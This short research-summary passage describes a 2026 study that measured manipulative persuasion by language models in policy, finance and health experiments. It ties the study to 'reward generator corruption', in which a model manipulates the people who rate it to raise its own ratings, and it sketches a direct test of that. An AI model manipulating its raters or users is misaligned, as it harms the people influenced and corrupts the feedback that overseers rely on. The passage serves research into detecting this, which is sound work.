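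*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies models' influence on people in experiments on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how readily a model uses manipulative methods and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. This is only indirect evidence about reward generator corruption, because a model that can change people won't necessarily do so to improve its own ratings. A direct test would train a model on the ratings of people it could influence and compare their ratings of the same events before and after, as Hibbard's δ does.
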